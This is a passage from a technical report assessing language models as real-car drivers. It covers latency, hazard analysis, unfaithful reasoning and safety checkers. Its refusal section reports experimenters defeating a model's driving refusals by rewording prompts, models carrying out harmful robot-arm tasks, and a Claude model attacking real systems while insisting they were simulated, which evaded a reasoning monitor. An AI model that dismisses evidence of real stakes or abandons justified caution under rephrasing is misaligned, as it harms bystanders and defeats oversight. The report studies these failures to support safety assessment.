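At 50 km/h with 40 metres of clear view, the total delay can be at most 1.9 seconds. Each of the four models has a median delay longer than that, before the car's own response time is added.

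These results are optimistic, mainly because they assume that the camera captures a frame at the moment the hazard appears. If a pedestrian stepped out just after a frame, the model would not receive an image of them until the next one. On its successful run, Astra called `observe` about once every 10 seconds. Adding that wait to the 4.9-second delay gives nearly 15 seconds, which lowers the highest speed from 26.5 km/h to just under 10. From 50 km/h, the car would need about 218 metres to stop. Astra might call `observe` more often in traffic, but each extra call also takes time.

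The calculation also assumes that the model recognises the hazard in the first frame that shows it. The braking system that Sharma and colleagues study waits until it has detected an obstacle in several frames, a sensible precaution against false alarms. This adds little delay at many frames per second, but at one frame every 10 seconds it would add at least 10 seconds.

### Bounding the slowest response

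Half of Astra's commands took longer than 4.9 seconds, and a hazard can appear during any delay. A safety case therefore needs an upper limit on the delay. For a computation, engineers call this limit the worst-case execution time. Que, Liu and Yao (2026) point out in *FALCON* that ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, calls for this kind of evidence rather than an average.

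It is hard to establish an upper limit on the delay when a model runs on a GPU. Que and colleagues ran the same small image-recognition network 100,000 times on several processors, always with the same input. In the worst run on a Jetson Orin, a processor for robots and vehicles, the slowest frame took 4.4 times as long as the median. On one data-centre GPU it took 23.6 times as long, although no other job was using that GPU. On another GPU, the ratio of slowest to median rose from 1.07 to 2.13 when a second job ran alongside. They conclude that a GPU's delay "can be measured but not bounded".

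They argue that a true bound also requires the same amount of computation for every input. A language model whose reasoning varies in length does not meet that condition. In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that on a DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer, the model generated about 10 tokens per second and normally stopped after 11 to 20, so decoding took one or two seconds. But the software allows up to 256 tokens, which would take about 25 seconds. Jeon and colleagues never saw more than 20 tokens, yet they kept the limit at 256 because a lower one might impair the model's reasoning. An assessor who wants a guarantee must either use 25 seconds as the bound or test the model again under a lower limit.

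A high percentile of the delay is a weaker substitute for a bound. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025) scores safety-critical tasks on the delay that 99.9 per cent of responses stay within. For a system that makes ten decisions a second, that still allows one late decision every 100 seconds on average. The benchmark uses only the 90th percentile for Llama 3.1 8B, the one language model it covers, because its designers do not regard the task as safety-critical. DrivingBench is far too small to establish either a bound or a high percentile, since its four models sent only 64 motion commands in total.

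Long reasoning has already ruled out some models for much simpler jobs in cars. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), researchers tested language models that convert a driver's spoken requests into vehicle actions. They gave up on testing Gemini 3 Pro Preview because it was so slow, and they judged models that reason step by step unsuitable where a car needs tight, bounded response times.

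Hosting adds delays that nobody in the car can control. When other customers of the same servers send a surge of requests, a queue forms. *Denial of Deadline* (2026) shows that an attacker can cause such a surge by exploiting the time a service needs to add capacity. The answers may still be correct, but they arrive after their deadline and the receiving system discards them. The mobile connection also varies, and an outage has no maximum length. In DrivingBench, both the laptop and the car's computer depended on one phone hotspot.

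Sharma and colleagues defend cloud computing for real-time driving, and their argument is sound for the case they study. A remote server is faster overall whenever the network delay is smaller than the computing time it saves:

$$\tau_{\text{network}} < \tau_{\text{on-board}} - \tau_{\text{cloud}}.$$

Good connections now have round trips in the low tens of milliseconds, so a powerful server can beat a weak on-board computer at detecting obstacles. But the check they use to choose a configuration relies on average conditions, and they note that designing for the worst case would sacrifice performance most of the time. If a model takes five seconds to respond, the connection adds little to the typical delay, but it still matters because on rare occasions the answer comes very late or not at all.

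Nobody can guarantee that a hosted model will respond in time, so something in the car has to act when it doesn't. Que and colleagues built a timer that publishes the previous output, marked as stale, whenever a new one is late. In tests on a specialised chip with a stand-in workload, all 300,000 outputs arrived no more than 10.2 milliseconds after a 100-millisecond deadline. The timer limits how long the car waits for an output but not how old the information in it is, so a repeated output would omit a pedestrian who first appeared during the missed frame. Their complete vision system takes about 1.3 seconds per frame, which is far too slow to produce fresh results by the same deadline.

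DrivingBench uses a cruder version of this timer, which brakes the car when a command expires. The shortest duration a model can request is 5 seconds, so at 50 km/h the car would travel 69 metres before braking.

### Delays of models trained for driving

Training a model for driving does not by itself make it fast. Huang and colleagues timed 11 driving models on one type of GPU. Conventional driving networks took 63 to 85 milliseconds, while every vision-language-action model and every model that predicts how the scene will develop took 0.49 to 4.1 seconds. *AutoMoT* (2026), which presents a faster model, lists longer times for some rivals: 7.7 seconds for OpenEMMA, and 10.5 seconds for AutoVLA in its slow reasoning mode. Both times are longer than Astra's median.

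*Alpamayo-R1* reports a delay of 99 milliseconds alongside its road test in a real vehicle. This is the figure most likely to mislead an assessor. NVIDIA measured it on a workstation GPU. Generating 40 tokens of reasoning took 70 of the 99 milliseconds, a rate of about 570 tokens per second. Li and colleagues measured only 56 tokens per second for the released Alpamayo 1.5 on the same type of GPU. The model behind the 99-millisecond figure was therefore probably much smaller or heavily optimised, but the published breakdown does not give its size. Alpamayo 1.5 took 3.77 seconds on a Jetson Thor, a computer meant for use inside vehicles and robots.

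The next table shows the speed each delay would allow with 40 metres of clear view. Most of these delays cover inference only, so the real limits are lower.

| System | Hardware | Delay | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional driving networks (Huang and colleagues) | Workstation GPU | 63–85 ms | 83–84 km/h |
| Alpamayo-R1, size not given (*Alpamayo-R1*) | Workstation GPU | 99 ms | 83 km/h |
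| Alpamayo 1.5 (Li and colleagues) | Workstation GPU | 717 ms | 69 km/h |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (Li and colleagues) | Jetson Thor | 3.77 s | 33 km/h |
| Alpamayo 1 (Jeon and colleagues) | DGX Spark | about 4 s | 31 km/h |
| OpenEMMA (*AutoMoT*) | Consumer GPU | 7.7 s | 18 km/h |

A delay makes it harder both to stop in time and to stay in the lane. In the simulations in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the models completed at least 91 per cent of routes with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay. With 200 milliseconds, they completed at most 8 per cent, and at least 83 per cent of runs ended in a collision.

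Huang and colleagues found that their real vehicle, which drove a 143-metre route at up to 4 metres per second, tolerated much more delay. A conventional network completed all its trips with an extra second of delay and failed both trips with an extra two seconds. The low speed probably explains part of the difference. The way the car used late outputs may also explain part of it, because its controller followed a planned path and kept correcting for the car's current position. In simulation, they instead made the car repeat its last command whenever a plan missed a 500-millisecond deadline, and with one leading model it collided on 80 to 90 per cent of routes. Freezing the camera image for up to 3 seconds did little harm as long as the model still received the current speed and position.

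This finding counts against DrivingBench's interface, in which the car holds one steering setting until the next command arrives or the time runs out. If the model had supplied a path instead, the controller could have corrected for the car's movement between commands, but the experimenters had abandoned paths because the models judged distances so badly. A general-purpose model driving a car is therefore slow to respond and also has to use the control method that delay affects most.

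### Remedies and their costs

Developers often pair a slow model with a fast controller. LMDrive, a driving model built on a language model with 7 billion parameters, could not keep up with a simulator that updates 20 times a second, so it ran on every second step and repeated the old command in between. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) instead adds a component with 337 million parameters that issues a new command at every step, using the large model's stored internal state, which is refreshed less often. A similar arrangement cuts AutoMoT's delay from 117 to 37 milliseconds.

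The large model's knowledge still arrives late in this arrangement, so if a child runs into the road, the small component has to respond. An assessor should therefore treat that component as the driver in an emergency and ask what it learned from. Adding such an arrangement to a finished model is also difficult. Huang and colleagues tried three software wrappers that let planning and driving run in parallel. Two failed before completing a route, and the third covered 7 per cent of the route length and collided every time. A developer using a hosted model could not read the internal state that these designs depend on.

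Another way to tolerate delay is to plan further ahead. Suppose a model starts on a new frame as soon as it finishes the last plan. A plan based on a frame at time zero arrives at time $t$, and its replacement arrives at $2t$, so each plan must cover at least twice the delay. Alpamayo plans 6.4 seconds ahead, which allows a delay of up to 3.2 seconds. On the Jetson Thor, where the delay is 3.77 seconds, the car would have no plan for about a second in every cycle. A longer plan would close that gap, but the stopping-distance limits would stay the same because no plan can account for a pedestrian who was not in the frame it was based on.

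Distilling a model into a smaller one reduces the delay itself. Huang and Hua (2026), in *RT-VLA*, distilled a driving model called SimLingo into a smaller model that ran 44.8 times faster when it produced only driving commands and 7.9 times faster when it also produced language. They suggest producing the language afterwards, from recordings, to explain critical moments. KE:SAI's 68-million-parameter model beat Alpamayo in simulation, which is evidence that a small on-board model can drive well on average. But a smaller model may lose the knowledge of rare events that is the main argument for using a general-purpose model.

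A model that runs on board must also fit in the memory of the car's computer. In *Efficient Block-Layer Parallel Inference for Vision-Language-Action on Hybrid Architectures* (2026), a driving model called Orion could not run on a test vehicle alongside the rest of the driving software because the GPU had too little memory. It ran only after the researchers split the work between the GPU and the ordinary processor. A model that fits can still be too slow. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, Orion took about a second per output and missed every deadline, and the car never left its starting point.

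Developers can also make a large model generate its output faster. Li and colleagues had a small model draft several reasoning tokens at once for the large one to check, reused computation from earlier frames, skipped steps in trajectory generation and stored the weights at lower precision. Together these changes cut Alpamayo 1.5's delay from 717 to 151 milliseconds on the workstation GPU, and from 3.77 seconds to 944 milliseconds on the Jetson Thor. The average error of the best of six predicted trajectories rose from 0.77 to 0.84 metres. In 100 simulated clips, the collision rate fell from 19 to 15 per cent, but the rate of wrong-lane driving rose from 45 to 51 per cent. With so few clips, differences this small could easily be chance, so the test shows no large loss of safety but cannot rule out a small one.

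*VFlash* (Chou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and predicts all the coordinates of a trajectory in a single pass. On robot-arm tasks, this reduced both errors and delay. But when the same method was used to locate objects in crowded images, the accuracy score fell from 60 to 39 per cent, and it recovered only when the original model redid the uncertain cases. That safeguard makes the computing time depend on the scene again, and a worst-case bound has to exclude that dependence.

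The simplest way to shorten the delay is to have the model reason less. Without its reasoning text, the model in *Alpamayo-R1* takes 29 milliseconds instead of 99. But in 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the version that reasoned left the road in 11 per cent of cases, against 17 per cent for the version that did not. A vehicle at 50 km/h travels about one metre in the extra 70 milliseconds, which is a small distance to accept if the improvement holds on real roads. At the same speed, it travels 68 metres during Astra's 4.9 seconds, so Astra's reasoning would have to become dozens of times faster before the added distance was similarly acceptable.

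## Listing the ways the model can fail

Slow answers are only one way a language model can fail as a driver. Engineers look for the others in a hazard analysis, where they go through everything the controller can do and consider how each action could endanger someone. They do this before testing begins because they use the resulting list to decide what to test for and which safeguards the car needs.

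### Going through the commands one at a time

A widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It suits a language model because the analyst can list the commands the controller can send without knowing how it chooses them. For each command, the analyst asks what would happen if it were missing, wrong, late, or in force for too long or too short a time.

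DrivingBench makes a manageable example because its models could do only two things to the car: set it in motion or stop it.

| What goes wrong | Possible cause | Effect on the road | How it would show | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new motion command | Long reasoning, a lost connection or a refusal | The car brakes and stands in its lane, where traffic may hit it | The current command expires with no successor | A fallback that can take the car out of traffic |
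| No stop command when a person steps out | No recent camera frame, or the model misses the person | Collision | Nothing in the model's output; only another sensor would show it | Independent emergency braking, safety driver |
| Steering in the wrong direction | Misread lane boundary | The car leaves its lane | The path crosses the boundary while the stated reason still sounds plausible | A separate check of the path, safety driver |
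| Correct command, wrong response from the car | Faulty speed control, slow steering | The car goes faster or turns less than intended | Measured speed or steering differs from the request | A check that compares the two |
| Correct command, but late | Long reasoning | The turn starts without enough room | The age of the frame behind the command | An age limit on frames, with braking beyond it |
| Command in force too long | Long duration requested, or a replacement lost or rejected | The car holds one steering setting while the road bends | Distance travelled since the last frame | A limit on distance per command |
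| Command ends too soon | Duration shorter than the model's delay | The car stops halfway through a turn | Expiry while the wheel is turned | A minimum overlap between commands |

The list exposes weaknesses that an observer of the runs could easily miss. DrivingBench's software rejected any request above 3.5 metres per second and switched itself off if the measured speed stayed above 6 metres per second for half a second. Neither limit applied when the car overshot the speed GPT-5.6 Sol had requested, because the car was too fast only relative to that request. Ramabadran and colleagues had measured the same fault in calibration runs, where requests of 0.8 to 1.5 metres per second produced speeds of 1.6 to 2.4 on the first command from rest. A check that compared measured speed with requested speed would have detected this overshoot.

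A safeguard can also create a hazard. When DrivingBench's software rejects a command, the previous one stays in force. If the car was driving straight and the model commanded a sharp left turn at 4 metres per second, the software would reject the whole command because the speed was over the limit, and the car would continue straight ahead. The software already reduces excessive steering to the limit, and doing the same with speed would preserve the turn.

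The interface also accepts commands of up to 60 seconds and 3.5 metres per second, so a single command could carry the car 210 metres, well beyond the length of the course. It lets any conversation connected to the car replace the current command, so a wrong command need not come from the model that is driving.

Engineers can trace most of the causes in the table to a part, a setting or a line of code. But a language model can also send a wrong command, or none at all, when every part is working and its output looks normal, so the causes of these failures need separate treatment.

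### Answers that do not depend on the image

If a model relies on camera images to drive, its answers should get worse when the images do. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with DriveBench, a benchmark of 19,200 images and 20,498 questions about driving scenes. They ran 12 vision-language models in 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of degradation such as fog, water on the lens and lost frames, and no image at all.

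On multiple-choice questions about what another road user was doing, GPT-4o scored 59.0 per cent with a clean image and 59.5 per cent with a black one. People scored 93.3 per cent with clean images. Damaging the images sharply reduced people's accuracy but hardly changed that of most models. Without the black-image test, the models' steady scores could have been mistaken for robustness.

The models could guess because the questions gave the object's position in the picture, and a car near the middle of the front view is usually going straight on. LLaVA-1.5 answered "Going Ahead" whatever the image showed. Some models did depend on the picture. The largest version of Qwen2-VL scored 60.0 per cent with it and 23.5 per cent without it, which is more reassuring to an assessor than a score that stays the same when the picture is removed.

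Xie and colleagues also found that the models could often tell that an image was bad but mentioned it only when asked. When the question referred to the snow in the scene, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 8 points. Models given such questions expressed more doubt, and some replied that they could not answer from the image. These responses lower the score but are safer in a car. A driving interface could ask about image quality with every frame, but this would add delay.

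The models in DriveBench are now old, but tests from 2026 show similar weaknesses in newer ones. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six small open models nearly 27,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. They added fog, rain or snow to clear scenes and left everything else the same. On average, the models changed their answer in 29 per cent of cases, and the least responsive model did so in 13 per cent. Some answers should stay the same in any weather, so the ideal figure is below 100 per cent, but the test does not establish what it is.

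The night scenes are better evidence. All six models scored higher at night than on clear days, even though it is easier to see on a clear day. This is probably because the cautious answer is usually correct at night, so a model can score well by choosing it without examining the scene. Gangisetty and colleagues also found that five of the six models scored near or below chance on questions containing a negation, which is a serious defect in a controller that receives its instructions in words.

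A driver must also recognise when the view does not show enough. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) tests this with matched pairs of questions. One version gives the model every camera view and moment it needs, while the other leaves out something essential, so the correct response is to decline to answer. The best model without extra training answered 67 per cent of the questions correctly when the evidence was there. But a model responded correctly to both versions and located all the evidence in the images for only 22 per cent of the pairs.

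Training on such pairs raised that figure to 63 per cent for one model, Gemma-4-12B, so developers can reduce this weakness. A general-purpose model used as supplied would not have had that training. In DrivingBench, the equivalent of declining to answer is to observe again or stop, and Sol did neither when it relied on the colours of the cones.

None of these three studies tested the models that drove the Corolla. GPT-6 Astra's completed run is good evidence that it used the images, because a model that ignored them could hardly have followed a lane through three turns. Sol's mistake about the colours looks more like the failures in these studies, since it could see the cones but interpreted them by a rule that did not apply. Ramabadran and colleagues have released the frames each model received. Anyone with access to the models could replay those frames, black out or swap some, and count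 how often the commands change.

Text in the scene, such as a sign, can also redirect a model.

### Stated reasons that do not match the action

An assessor can't assume that the reasons the DrivingBench models gave with their commands explain why the car moved as it did. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between functional reasoning, which improves the driving, and faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model actually chose its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful, or faithful without being functional.

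Some model designs make faithful reasoning unlikely. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, describes systems that use the same image data to produce the text and the path separately, so the path does not explicitly depend on the text. Such a system can follow a safe path and give a misleading explanation of it.

The path a model produces may depend only weakly on its reasoning, even when it writes the reasoning first. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four driving models by editing the reasoning before each model produced its path. They measured how far the path moved, subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase, and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

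Changing Alpamayo 1.5's stated decision, for instance from nudging left to nudging right, moved its path by an average of 0.64 metres, while blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres. In another model, AutoVLA, deleting the reasoning moved the path more (0.67 metres) than changing the decision in it (0.26 metres), so the presence of some text mattered more than its content.

This independence can improve safety, because when the reasoning contains a mistake, a path based on the camera images instead is safer. But it also makes the reasoning weaker evidence, since an assessor who reads it learns only part of what determined the path.

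Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' unedited statements matched their paths. On one dataset, AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in 71 of 155, slightly below chance. The measure is based only on which side the path ends on, so a small nudge to the right on a road that bends left could count as a mismatch. That may explain part of Alpamayo's result, since some of its statements describe such nudges. The result is still far below the agreement score of 0.85 that *Alpamayo-R1* reports after training for consistency, though the two studies measured agreement differently. An assessor who receives such a score should ask what counted as a match.

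A model's driving can improve without its stated reasons improving. Foutter and colleagues compared an Alpamayo model before and after a further round of training on 200 samples, and had an annotator judge whether the reasons fitted the scene. The extra training often improved the path even where the reasons stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a planner to give faithful reasons, and it responded to rare, artificially altered scenes 1.6 times as much as a leading model did. Faithful reasoning may therefore improve the driving as well as the evidence the reasons provide, at least in the unusual situations that people want a language model in the car to handle.

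*Commit2Drive* (2026) reports that audits of driving models often find reasoning that is weakly tied to the scene or the path. One possible safeguard is a run-time monitor that looks for mismatches, as in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026). The main difficulty is comparing the reasoning with the path, because the reasoning refers to things in the scene, such as a van to give way to, while the path is only a list of positions. The comparison would be easier with DrivingBench's interface, where the command is in plain terms. A simple program could notice a command to steer right when the stated reason calls for steering left.

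Such a program would have missed the four failures, one for each model, that Ramabadran and colleagues present in most detail, because in each the final command agreed with the stated reason. When Sol drove over the line of cones, its command and its reason both followed from the same mistake about the colours. Only a person or a separate perception system can catch that mistake, by comparing the reason with the actual scene.

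Language models generate their output from beginning to end, and DrivingBench lists the reason after the steering, speed and duration. A model that fills in the fields in that order writes the command before the reason. The actual grounds for the command may be in the model's hidden reasoning.

The model's stated reasons are still useful because an assessor can check them. If the model writes that a line of cones is on its left, the camera frame will show whether this is true. If it writes that it is slowing down for a pedestrian, the assessor can erase the pedestrian from the frame and run the model again. If the model still slows down, something else caused it to.

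### Different commands for the same scene

Engineers usually expect a controller to produce the same output for the same input, so they can reproduce a failure in the laboratory. Language models often don't do this. Part of the variation is deliberate, because a setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely next token. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely token, but its output can still vary.

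In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), about 24 per cent of repeated runs of GPT-4o mini and 9 per cent of those of a small Llama model produced distinct outputs at temperature zero. Slight changes to the input raised these figures to 57 and 27 per cent. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examines how noise in the computation causes this variation. The noise slightly shifts the token probabilities, which can change the token the model selects and therefore the text that follows.

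Many of these differences are only in the wording, which is harmless if the command stays the same. Evidence that a more recent model also changes its decisions comes from autism screening, a field far from driving. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 43 video clips of children several times, and its verdict changed between runs for 16 to 37 per cent of the clips, depending on the configuration. The changes were concentrated in borderline cases, so the rate for driving would depend on how many scenes are borderline for the model. The first turn of the DrivingBench course may have been such a scene, given how often the models misread it.

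A steady average can hide changes in individual responses. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of when vision-language models refuse requests, found that individual responses changed between runs at temperature zero while overall rates stayed within a few percentage points. One model's baseline rate was 51, 54 and 53 per cent in three rounds. A model could likewise pass the same share of driving scenes in every round of testing but fail different scenes each time.

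Assessors therefore need to repeat each scene. If a model sends a dangerous command in a particular scene with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent repeats all look safe is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If the probability of failure $p$ is 5 per cent, ten repeats have a 60 per cent chance of showing no failure, and it takes 59 repeats to bring that chance below 5 per cent. These figures apply only to a single frozen scene. On the road, a slightly different steering command changes the next camera frame, so two runs that began identically can soon face different situations.

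Variation also complicates the investigation of a crash. Investigators who send the recorded frames to the same model may get a harmless command back, which would not prove that the model issued a harmless command before the crash. The car has to record every command when the model issues it, and investigators have to rerun the scene many times to learn whether the command that caused the crash was typical or rare.

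### Refusals and the description of the situation

A model's behaviour can also depend on how people describe the situation to it. During the development of DrivingBench, GPT-6 Astra sometimes accepted a prompt that openly described a real car, but it consistently refused when the observation tool identified the vehicle as real and the prompt included an instruction to treat that tool's output as the truth. Sol drove consistently with the same prompts and tools.

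Reassurance made Astra refuse even earlier. When the experimenters told it that a licensed driver had a foot over the brake and that the car had completed more than ten supervised runs, it refused before calling any tool. In other conversations it said it was ready, then refused when the operator gave the signal to start. Once it called its earlier refusal a mistake and then refused again.

Ramabadran and colleagues conclude that Astra's refusals depended on how explicitly and how often the setup stressed the real physical stakes, not on any single word. Every reassurance stressed those stakes again. The refusals ended only after the experimenters reworked the prompt and the tools to emphasize the stakes less.

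There is a good case that Astra was right to refuse. Nobody had designed or tested it for driving, and it could not confirm that a person was at the brake. A human who had never driven would be wise to decline. If the refusal was a proper safeguard, the experimenters removed it by changing the description while the car and its dangers stayed the same. They had reason to consider the refusal excessive, given the empty lot, the low speed and the safety driver. But someone who wanted to use the model on a busier road could change the description in the same way.

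A refusal is hazardous in a moving car because the current command runs out and the car brakes wherever it is. When the experimenters told models during development that the task was a simulation, some began to drive but stopped once they concluded from the camera images that the car was real. No model refused during the final trial, but eleven short attempts are too few to rule out refusals.

Which of these two readings applies depends on when the model refuses. Before departure, a refusal is harmless and may prevent a crash, so the system should accept it. During a drive, the model needs a way to object that leaves the car safe, such as requesting a minimal risk condition, and the car needs a fallback in case the model just stops sending commands. An assessor should not count refusal as a safeguard at either time, because a change in wording can make the model comply.

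Experiments with robot arms give a second reason not to rely on a model to refuse harmful requests. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models, including Astra, Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, on RoboHarm, a benchmark of five harmful tasks such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73 per cent of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, but only 18 to 25 per cent of the time when they controlled a simulated arm, depending on the interface. On a real robot, where the models set the position of the grippers, six of them refused in 18 per cent of 612 trials. Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

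Sun and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. Often the model misidentified the object and so never recognised the danger. In other cases it identified the object but failed to work out the consequences. Models went ahead with the burner task in 174 runs and never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in any of them, although the same models cited these dangers in text. Sometimes a model recognised the object and the action but carried on anyway. Other decisions depended on uncertainty about what an object was. Each task had only one wording, and a different wording could change the exact rates, but the gap between text and action is too large to depend on such details.

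Only 12 of the 214 refusals on the real robot came mid-task, and in 11 of those the warning sign was already visible in the first frame. The models apparently checked for harm at the start and rarely again. If driving is similar, models may rarely refuse mid-drive, which reduces one hazard, but they would also be unlikely to reconsider when a safe drive becomes dangerous.

Ramabadran and colleagues point out an odd contrast between Astra's behaviour in two experiments. It refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions in an early RoboHarm report, but in the other experiment it repeatedly refused to drive slowly round an empty car park. Astra may react to descriptions that sound dangerous, and a real car sounds more dangerous than a can and a burner. Or it may have failed to recognise the harm in the robot tasks. On either explanation, its refusals are a poor guide to the actual danger. *The Uncontrolled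 Variable* found that refusals also shift with properties of an image that have nothing to do with the request.

Refusal would be of limited use in driving even if it were reliable. Chatbots learn to reject requests that are harmful almost anywhere, such as those for bomb-making instructions. The roboticist George Pappas argues in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* that robots need to recognise when their surroundings make a reasonable request dangerous. Nearly every driving command is a reasonable request, so safety depends on reading the scene correctly each time. For example, going straight ahead at 1 metre per second is harmless in an empty lane but dangerous when a child is in front of the bumper.

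A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real surroundings as simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite clear evidence that they were real.

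Anthropic then reran the model from points within the incident, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the setting was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the actual incident, another model stopped on its own once it recognised that its target was real, but it continued the attack in most reruns, so its good behaviour may have been luck. These were hacking exercises with some safeguards switched off, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

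Some DrivingBench models that were told they were in a simulation noticed that the car was real and refused, while Mythos 5 explained away signs that its situation was real. A model that mistakes a real road for a simulation might take risks it would otherwise avoid, and one that behaves well in a simulator might refuse on the road. Assessors should therefore test the model with the exact prompt and tool outputs that the car will use, and also vary how the situation is described to see whether the driving changes.

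The incidents are also further reason not to take a model's explanations at face value. Anthropic first reported that its models had attacked real targets, apparently because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It now regrets making such strong claims based on what the models wrote. One of its newer monitoring systems, which reads the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning described the environment as simulated. A monitor in a car would have the same weakness if it relied on the driving model's description of the road.

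## Placing independent limits and a fallback around the model

Engineers prefer a safeguard that takes its own measurements and ignores the driving model's reasoning. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, first proposed for safely testing new, complex controllers on critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers also call the high-performance controller the doer and the monitor the checker.

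*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement as separating capability from authority. The language model may be the most capable part of the car, but its commands take effect only while the monitor's conditions hold. The monitor can block or alter a single command and leave the model in charge (shielding), or hand the car to the safe controller (switching). The safe controller can be a much worse driver than the model, as long as it is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the car safe.

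### One command through a checker

One DrivingBench command set the steering to 30 per cent right and the speed to 1.2 metres per second for 12 seconds. A full checker would first test whether the command's steering, speed and duration are within fixed limits, and whether the camera frame used to choose it is recent enough. These tests require no information about the surroundings.

The checker then predicts the path. A 30 per cent request turns the Corolla's steering wheel by 54 degrees, which puts the car on a circle with a radius $R$ of about 40 metres. After travelling $s = 14.4$ metres, the car is to the right of its original line by

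$$R\left(1 - \cos\frac{s}{R}\right) \approx 2.6 \text{ metres},$$

which is enough to leave an ordinary lane on a straight road. But cars do not follow commands exactly, as the speed overshoot in GPT-5.6 Sol's third attempt showed. A careful checker therefore computes a reachable set, which contains every position the car could occupy at each moment once such errors are allowed for.

The checker then compares the prediction with obstacles. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the safety controller takes over when the car's reachable set overlaps an obstacle or the reachable set of another vehicle. Finally, the checker passes the command, clamps it (for example by shortening the 12 seconds to 4) or replaces it with the safe controller's command. A pedestrian could step out during those 12 seconds, so the checker has to repeat the prediction and the comparison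 many times a second until the command ends.

*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) puts a checker of this kind around GPT-4o. The model ranks three combinations of a speed action and a lane action. The checker tests them in order, and the car carries out the first that passes. If none passes, or the model does not answer in time, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory prepared in advance.

In one scenario, the car was approaching a German junction at 7.7 metres per second with an instruction to "drive faster". GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane. The checker rejected this because after 2.4 seconds the vehicle ahead would leave no collision-free position. It also rejected the second choice, changing lane at a steady speed, but accepted the third, slowing down in the same lane. When Lin and colleagues also required the action to obey traffic rules, the third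 choice failed too, because the car was already going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly. The fail-safe trajectory then brought the car to a standstill.

### What DrivingBench's limits could catch

DrivingBench's software performs only the first of these steps, the bounds check, and adds a few limits on how the car responds.

| Limit | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
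| Rejection of requests above 3.5 m/s | An excessive speed request | A wrong direction at a permitted speed |
| Switch-off when measured speed stays above 6 m/s for half a second | Runaway acceleration | Smaller overshoots, such as Sol's |
| Braking when a command expires | A model or connection that has stopped responding | Any hazard that appears before the command expires, up to 60 seconds later |
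| Steering held to the car's range and to 100 degrees of wheel movement a second | A sudden swerve | A smooth turn towards a kerb |
| openpilot's engagement and fault checks | Faults in the car or its inputs | A working car that carries out a bad command |

None of these limits uses information about pedestrians, kerbs or cones. Ramabadran and colleagues report that the car never reached 3 metres per second, so the 6-metre cut-off never acted, and the safety driver had to end all ten failed attempts. The expiry limit only starts the braking, so the car could still roll into a cone, a risk described in Grok's output after its second attempt.

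The speed ceiling was probably the most valuable limit, although it cannot detect hazards either. At 3.5 metres per second, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops within about a metre, so the safety driver could react late and still prevent a crash. At road speeds, the driver would lose that margin, and the other limits would still miss the same hazards.

### A safe following distance

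To compare a path with obstacles, the checker needs a rule for how close the vehicle may come to them. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out the best-known one, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which was developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. Its rules aim to ensure that the automated car never causes a crash. They cannot rule out every crash, because a car with traffic on all sides cannot stop the others from hitting it.

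For a car following another in the same direction, the worst case is that the front car suddenly brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating. The smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a_{\text{accel}}\rho)^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+$$

where

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars,
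- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time,
- $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time,
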